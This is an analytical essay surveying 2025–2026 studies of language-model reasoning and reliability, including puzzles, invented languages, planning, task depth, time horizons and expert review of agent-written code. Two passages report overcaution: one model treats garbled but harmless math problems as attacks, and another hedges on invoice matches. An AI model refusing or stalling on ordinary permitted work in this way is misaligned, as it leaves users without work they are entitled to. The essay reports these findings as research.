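*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ability to define concepts with their ability to use them. Models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme. The researchers argued that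 we can use exam questions written for people to judge a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. The models they tested all date from 2024 or early 2025.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Models that wrote out their reasoning solved small puzzles well, but beyond a certain size they failed every time, even when the researchers gave them the method.

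Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones. The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, since no answer could have been right. The length limit explains less, because models were already failing at around ten disks, whose 1,023 moves would have fitted. But even at 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting 1,023 moves in a row right is only 36%. The puzzles therefore tested reliability over a long stretch of shallow work at least as much as reasoning.

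### Smaller effects in later tests

The effect of new names and numbers now looks doubtful even for some models of that period. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison on older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using stricter statistics and several wordings of the prompt. For five of the models, the effect disappeared under every wording.

Irrelevant clauses also do less damage than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 arithmetic problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problem contained distracting context. The kiwi clause is harmful because it looks like part of the calculation, and extra length does not seem to be the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic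 Fragility* (2026) padded the problems with harmless filler, and accuracy changed by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 when they reasoned in writing first.

Results on harder mathematics are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school pupils. All of the models handled substituted words fairly well. Distorted syntax and visual rearrangements of the text hurt open models badly, and the performance of two of them, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, dropped by an average of 53% and 47% across all 13 transformations. Most closed models held up, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%. The paper attributes this to safety training that led the model to mistake garbled text for an attack. If so, the drop mostly reflects the model's caution rather than its mathematical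 ability.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), accuracy fell when researchers shuffled the clauses of logic problems, which leaves the logic unchanged. The researchers also took 50 clauses and added a copy of them under new names. Recognizing the copy would have halved the work, but the models rarely did so, and the problem was about as hard for them as one with 100 different clauses.

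By 2026, altered wording mainly caused errors in small and open models. The 65% figure from 2024 is the worst case among that year's models and does not describe current ones.

### Invented languages

An altered problem still resembles its original. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead invented language rules that conflict with the patterns in ordinary text. "Stochastic parrot" is critics' term for a system that strings words together by statistical association, with no access to meaning. The researchers described each rule in English, without examples, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five systems: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

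One family of rules used letter pairs that hardly ever occur in English. The systems wrote a story from a prompt that either left the pairs out, listed them but asked for ordinary English, or presented them as the building blocks of a new language to write in. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 0% without the list, 0.2% with the list and a request for English, and 57% when it had to use the new language. Seeing the pairs can't by itself explain this difference, because the last two prompts contained the same list. Llama was the exception, as its output in the new language wasn't reliably different from its output when it saw the list but was asked for English.

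Another family of problems required a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" for each main verb. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all five systems chose verbs less similar to the main verbs.

Under the hardest rules, models had to translate while satisfying 15 or more constraints at once. For example, an ending that marked the past tense in one invented language marked the future in the other. In one version, the correct answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with written reasoning reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

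Zimmerman's team set out only to refute the claim that models can do no more than reuse familiar word patterns, and a few exact matches are enough to do that. These matches are not evidence of reliability, and the team did not present them as such. The tasks are shallow work because the prompt supplies every rule. The results show that a model can do shallow work in a form that is probably new to it, although it does worse the less the form resembles English.

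### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' uneven results on planning problems reflect one ability or several. A planning problem gives a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal, as in a puzzle about delivering parcels by truck. The team put 1,040 questions of eight kinds to three families of open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

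They then used a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest description that fitted well had two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Each θ is a model's level on one ability, and each *b* is the level the question requires. The two chances multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model that is 3 units above the required level on one ability and 2 units below it on the other has a 0.95 × 0.12 chance of success, or about 11%. If the surplus could offset the deficit, the chance would be σ(1), or 73%.

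The team called the abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Structural enumeration covers which states any sequence of actions could reach and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely improved structural enumeration. The evidence for two abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the share of held-out answers predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%.

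The team also trained a *probe* on the Qwen3.5 models. This simple classifier takes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and predicts whether a proposed solution is valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, and the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. This was most common on questions about the result of an action, where the probe was right 88% of the time. On whether an action could ever become possible, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, so there the models seem to lack the information as well as failing to use it.

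This suggests that some failures happen between a model's internal state and its answer, but the comparison favours the probe. The researchers trained it on correct labels, and it may have picked up signs of validity that the model doesn't use to reach a verdict. The averages also include models with as few as 0.8 billion parameters.

Interventions give stronger evidence. On questions about whether a state can be reached, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 57% with ordinary written reasoning, 70% when researchers gave it a complete, verified list of reachable states, and 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list itself. Most of its failures came from programs that described the puzzle wrongly or listed the wrong states, which a program can do while still running without errors. Whenever a program produced a correct list, the final answer was right. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*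 (2026) reports a similar weakness on altered school arithmetic, where writing a program to solve the problem was the method least robust to changes in names and numbers.

Models recognised answers more easily than they produced them, as GPT-4o did with rhymes. When asked whether actions could ever become possible, they were right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 3% of the time when they had to write the answer themselves. Guessing explains part of that gap, since it gets half of yes-or-no questions right. None of this work covers the largest commercial models, which may be much better at structural enumeration.

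### New games

In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Lunt tested the theory that models can apply existing insights but not find new ones. The players were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a program that moved at random, and five people who shared the role of one player. They played chess, Go on a small board, Connect 4, and three new games Lunt had designed, each resembling one of the classics. Every player faced every other once at each game, for a total of 90 matches. Lunt predicted that models would do worse against people on complex games than on simple ones, improve less between generations on complex games, and do worse on new games than on classic ones.

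The table adds up the points for each pair of games. A win is one point and a draw half a point, so the maximum is 10.

| Pair of games | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: chess and Fantastical Chess | 2.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Medium: Go and Shove | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Simple: Connect 4 and Hugs and Kisses | 3 | 10 | 5 |

People did better than GPT-5 on the complex games and much worse on the simple ones, as Lunt had predicted. Lunt also described absurd blunders, such as GPT-4.1 losing its queen to a lone king. But people and GPT-5 played each other only twice at complex games, so one different result would have changed the comparison considerably. The evidence on progress between generations is weaker still. GPT-5's total beat GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on complex games and by only slightly more, 7 points, on simple ones. A reader objected that the models were clearly improving on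 both.

The prediction about new games was wrong. GPT-5 scored 13 of 15 points on the classic games and 14 of 15 on the new ones, so it can't have depended much on memorised play. People's score fell from 14 to 9.5, mostly because of one bad result in Hugs and Kisses. This is unexpected if people's advantage lies in finding new insights, although Lunt pointed out that a single game leaves little time to find any. Lunt called the experiment a pilot and would have preferred each participant to play each game 100 times.

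Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, the research group had found little evidence that the models learned from experience. This result fits Lunt's point about fixed parameters better than the 90 games do, because practice should help a player who can form new insights.

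Scores on unfamiliar games can change quickly. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of game-like environments without instructions. Players have to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

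A change of setup raised the same model's score by about 30 points, so a low score on a test like this may partly reflect the tools around the model. The rise since March is hard to explain if models can't cope without a familiar solution to apply. It is easier to explain if the limit is whether answers can be checked, because developers can train models on similar games even if they never see the test games.

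### Why a long task can be shallow

Many benchmarks for agents rely on length to make tasks demanding. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, showed that length mixes two different quantities. They studied terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. A *turn* is one batch of commands and the output that follows. The *work* in a task is the smallest number of command lines, including lines of any files the agent has to write, that would complete it if the agent already knew the state of the machine. *Task depth* is the number of turns that have to happen in sequence, because the agent can't choose the next commands until it has read the last output. Formally,

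task depth = min over π of [ max over *e* in *E* of *n*(π, *e*) ]

Here π is a strategy, a rule that chooses each batch of commands based on the instructions and the outputs so far. *E* is the set of possible starting states, which differ only in details the instructions leave open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. The reference solution, adapted to those details, must work in every state. The function *n*(π, *e*) gives the number of turns π needs from state *e*, or infinity if it never succeeds. Task depth is therefore the fewest turns in which a single strategy can solve the task from every state in *E*. Because depth uses the maximum over states, a lucky guess about the starting state doesn't reduce it.

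Suppose a file lists ten steps, and each step takes one short command and needs the answer to the step before. The agent can print the file in its first turn. In its second, it can send a script that runs all ten commands and passes each answer to the next. It needs both turns because it can't write commands for steps it hasn't read. The task depth is therefore 2 and the work is about ten lines, even though the steps form a chain.

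If the answer to each step is the key that decrypts the next, the agent can't read step 2 until it has solved step 1. Because the model also can't intervene while a script is running, each step takes its own turn, and task depth rises to at least 10. The work hardly changes, because someone who already knew all the steps could still send the commands all at once. Huang, Hua and colleagues used tasks like these to check their method. With a limit of three turns, their two measuring models passed all 12 runs on lists they could read from the start, but no model passed an encrypted version with only six steps.

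A task can be very long but have almost no depth. Renaming a thousand files takes a person all afternoon, but an agent can do it with one script.

To estimate task depth in existing datasets, the team told agents that they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and recorded the smallest limit under which either model passed. They sampled 734 tasks from six datasets and obtained estimates for 401. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks they measured, 94% needed no more than three turns. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten tasks needed only one turn, so a model could send every command at once without looking at the results. For one of these datasets, TMax, its creators had reported an average of 16.3 turns per task, but that figure mostly reflected how the model tended to work. Tasks that people had written or reviewed were only slightly deeper.

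These percentages leave out every task that the main measuring model never solved, which may well include the deepest ones. But task depth helped predict which of the human-curated tasks other models would fail, even after the team allowed for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31 with pass rates). Only tasks that were deep and also required a lot of work were clearly harder.

The team then built 105 tasks in which the usual approach fails in a way that the agent can discover only by trying it. In one, a plain archive of a program unpacks elsewhere without error, but the program doesn't work there because its files still contain the old locations. The median depth of the solved tasks was 40. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47% of its runs. In one failure, GPT-6 Luna sent five commands in a single turn. The first stopped to wait for confirmation and took the other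 four as input, and the model ended that stage without reading the output.

Most of these tasks have six stages. Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the stages it reached, and at that rate it would pass all six about 46% of the time (0.88^6). A low score on a task with many stages may therefore reflect ordinary unreliability at each stage rather than the lack of some special ability.

Task depth measures dependence on facts that the text doesn't contain, which is one thing that makes work deep. It doesn't measure judgement, because a program decides whether each stage has succeeded. Work that needs judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run, can be deep even if it takes a single turn.

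### Fifty unpublished calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. Most contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. The team turned symbolic answers into hard-to-guess numbers and graded only the final result.

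OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average of less than $3 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without web access. The team first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions. No system solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that produces it. Its solution also involved some play on the terms in the question.

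This test has the same design as *GSM-Symbolic*, but its problems are about black holes instead of grade-school math. One problem requires adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original researchers about a day. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as a system that relied on surface form would. GPT-6 Astra made the adjustment. Even strong systems sometimes made this kind of mistake. On another problem, Opus 5.5 used the initial data from a paper instead of the data in the question, but it didn't do this without web access.

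Each system attempted the full set only once under each condition, so the scores are weak evidence of how reliably a system solves any single problem. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, and the team couldn't rule out that answers had leaked that way. These limitations only slightly weaken the main result, because the problems cover many specialties and the best system missed only one.

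Chandra's team described these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Few people could solve more than a fraction of them, but they are close to shallow work as defined here, because the method exists and someone else has chosen the question. The result therefore refutes the idea that models fail at anything difficult, but not Lunt's theory, because known techniques were enough.

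### What comes before a well-posed problem

Chandra and colleagues point out that people in physics have to build a theory, ask good questions about it and turn those questions into calculations before there is an answer to check. They also said, from experience they couldn't quantify, that current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull.

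Harder problems of the same type would not test these abilities. Researchers need an answer key to mark an altered or invented problem, so they have to decide beforehand what the question means, which facts matter and what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules and goals from the player, but its designers still chose a goal for each environment, and the environment responds to every move. A client who leaves half of the requirements unstated provides neither a fixed goal nor a response to every move. Of the 50 physics problems, 49 tested whether GPT-6 Astra could calculate correctly, and it did so on all 49, but none of the 50 called for dropping the question and asking a better one.

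## Repeated trials of the same task

To measure reliability, researchers have to run the same task several times, which the physics test didn't do. The usual measure is *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, whereas pass@*k* requires only one success. If a model has produced *n* answers and *c* of them are right, the estimate is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

which is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no error. With 10 answers, 8 of them right, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Pass@3 for the same answers is 100%, because any three of them include a right one.

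Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose that model A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both are right 90% of the time, but pass^10 is 90% for A and 35% for B. B's errors are easier to remove, since the majority answer from five runs will be right about 99% of the time. Majority voting does not help A, because it fails the same task every time, but its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

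### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

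To do ten times as many steps as reliably, a model has to make about a tenth as many errors per step. Two of the assumptions behind this calculation often fail, although it is popular with people who doubt that agents can do long tasks.

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that any mistake ruins the result, but an agent that runs a program and reads the error message can go back and fix the problem. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, and some, such as a false title with a working link, produce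 no error message.

The other assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose an agent copies 100 dates from paper forms into a spreadsheet. If it has a separate 1% chance of misreading each date, 63% of its spreadsheets will contain a mistake, usually only one or two. If it instead has a 1% chance of swapping day and month throughout, 99% of its spreadsheets will be perfect and the rest will be wrong almost everywhere. The average error rate is about the same, but the table above badly underestimates the second agent's chance of a flawless spreadsheet. Systematic errors also don't average out. If the form's layout leads the agent to swap day and month on every run, ten runs will produce the same wrong dates.

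### Humanity's First Exam

In late November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models can answer easy questions every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve basic arithmetic, formatting instructions or everyday physics. This is mostly shallow work, because the prompt supplies the material and the answer requires only familiar skills.

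*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 18 models, each of which answered every prompt six times without web search or code. The main score, *family pass^4*, requires a model to get all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers. Under the pass^4 formula, one wrong answer out of six lowers the score for a single prompt from 100% to 33%.

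OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single answers right and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Each of the top five solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they were evidently able to do all of these tasks, though not every time.

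GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families of questions. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If each answer had had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, that figure would have been only about 70% (0.978^16).

Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Since 42% of the prompts contained no picture, the overall scores probably understate the models' reliability on text alone.

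The scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that cause failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have made the test slightly harder for newer models from Google and Anthropic. The team also selected questions on which a failure would look absurd. Faisal reports that human raters still averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models.

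Even with these reservations, the exam counts against the idea that models do all shallow work reliably.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, and the research nonprofit METR measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

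P(success) = σ(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the planning study, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. Every time the task doubles in length, the value inside the brackets falls by *b*. The 50% horizon is the length at which that value is 0, so log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. At the 80% horizon, the value is about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (*a* − 1.39)/*b*. The 80% horizon is therefore always 1.39/*b* doublings shorter.

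*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's first published estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days later, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contains few very long tasks and that the model had solved most of the set. METR warned in May,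 when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 50% horizon was about 5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 14 times for Opus 4.6. This could mean that models are improving faster at completing very long tasks some of the time than at completing shorter ones reliably. The evidence is weak because METR enlarged its task set between the two measurements and the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

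A model's 50% success rate at its horizon can also be an average of tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have had the same result all six times. Trying again therefore helps with some tasks, but on many others GPT-5 behaves like model A, and a user who knows which tasks those are can do much better than the average suggests.

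Other researchers have questioned how precisely the horizons measure progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty changes so little between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rates can also move an 80% horizon like GPT-5's a long way, which makes it hard to estimate precisely.

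The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so their growth rate is better established than the length of task that any particular model can do.

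These results come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks. METR warns that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people grade the work as a whole. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models also designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

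Horizons may also be much shorter on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the METR horizons were estimated from scores on another index and the tasks differ.

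### Invoices and other office work

Routine office work is a more practical test of shallow work. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and sorting files. In 53,100 graded runs by 12 models, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%. Not all of this work is shallow, because an agent has to judge what to trust in files that include outdated records and sometimes planted malicious instructions.

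A smaller test suggests that paying for the most capable models doesn't guarantee reliability. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum, Rui Yang Teo describes a system of agents that finds and resolves errors in supplier invoices. Teo and a co-author at MIT built it with a company that handles more than $75 billion in invoices a year, and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices. The premium combination, which paired the strongest available reasoning model with a premium model for reading documents, came last, resolving 91% of the invoices without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

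Every failure came from identifying duplicates, which required the system to apply five competing rules at once. According to Teo, the strongest model overthought borderline matches and hedged where a more limited model flagged a duplicate. If hedging meant passing the invoice to a person, the score counts caution as failure. That may still suit a company that wants to save labour, but a company more worried about paying the same bill twice might prefer the cautious system.

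The ranking is also uncertain. On 44 invoices, a score of 91% means four failures. If the premium and mid-priced combinations were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four failures came from the same one. Even a perfect score on 44 invoices is consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and mentions no repeated runs, so the order might change in another run.

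The team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervising agent could send work back for another attempt. The second design was slower and used more computation, but both resolved the same invoices. A retry helps little when the first attempt was right or when the second repeats its mistake. Teo cautions that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that retries might matter more on the ambiguous cases that people find hardest.

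The result therefore applies to one system, one company and one kind of rule-based check. It is a good reason to test several models on a sample of the actual work before buying the most expensive one. It doesn't establish that stronger models are generally worse at shallow work. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the best score on Humanity's First Exam, which suggests otherwise. But Claude Fable 5.2, also among the strongest, failed at least one trial in about a quarter of the families, so how well a model solves hard problems is an imperfect guide to how consistently it solves easy ones.

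## The same work graded by a test and by an expert

Repeated trials show how often a model's work passes a check, but not whether the work that passes is any good. Researchers can find out by grading the same piece of work twice, once with an automatic test and once with an expert who judges whether it is usable. Because only the grading standard changes, this tests the distinction between shallow and deep work more directly than comparing two different tasks, which may also differ in length, difficulty and how often they appear in training data.

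Software suits this method well. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a *pull request*. Maintainers decide whether to *merge* it into the official version. Many projects also have automatic tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests measure only what somebody thought to specify. A maintainer also has to judge whether the change fits the rest of the program and whether other people can understand and alter it later.

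### Eighteen changes to two projects

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR took 18 requested changes from two large projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each change. METR gave the requests to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and then ran the tests that the developers had written for their own versions. The agent never saw these tests.

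The model passed the tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). The researchers then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of these by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge without more work.

| Defect | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
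| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of the 9 that needed any | 3 |
| Problems with formatting, style checks or data types | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor quality, such as long-winded or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every change had at least three of these five defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change fit to merge, or 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. Even 26 minutes is a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole job. The estimates are rough because the researchers made them by comparing each change with the finished human version.

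In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text at visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one character. The agent's version passed the tests and worked like the human one, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use an existing library function that counts such characters. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had received, while the human's returned nothing. The request specified neither behaviour, and no test covered the difference.

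These defects don't fit the simple version of the distinction between shallow and deep work. Formatting is shallow work, and the agent was told to run any style checks the project had, yet three of the four changes that passed the tests still had problems of this kind. METR's suggested explanation, which matches the checkability theory, could account for the poor documentation. But it doesn't easily explain the formatting problems, because style checks are as automatic as tests.

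Four passing changes are also a small sample. Even if half of all changes that pass the tests were fit to merge, there would be a one-in-16 chance that all four would be unfit. Both projects have unusually high standards, and a more elaborate agent might have done better.

### Maintainers as graders

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with maintainers as graders. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 requested changes to Python projects that uses hidden tests to decide whether a change is correct. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Nobody told them whether a model or a person wrote each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

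The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by the maintainers than by the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 barely more often than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

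The rise from no usable changes in 2025 to about half in 2026 is not evidence that models improved, because the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines in the first study and about 17 in the second. In the second study, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a defect in 14 of the 15 changes in the first.

The second study showed no sign that the gap was narrowing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but this difference was uncertain (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend in either direction. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

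Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI found that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to confirm one particular solution. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" on its page about the benchmark. But overly strict tests don't seem to have affected METR's result much. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the requests, they found a valid solution for only one.

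### Human work fails review too

People's work also fails review, and reviewers disagree with one another. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good work from models as often as good work from people. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 80%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the average gap between the two grades was 35 points, so the maintainers' strictness accounts for less than a third of it.

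The maintainers' doubts about the human changes were mostly about finishing touches, and they rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% complete. But fussiness about details can't explain the models' lower scores with maintainers, because even when METR counted any change more than 80% complete as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

The comparison is still unfair to the models in one way, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while the human changes were finished versions, and developers can usually revise their work after feedback before it is finished. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not interpret the gap as a basic limit on what models can do.

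Merge rates in ordinary use look much better for agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that projects merged 71% of them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison that found a similar rate for human pull requests, 73%, but only 37% for those from bots, the simpler automatic programs of the time.

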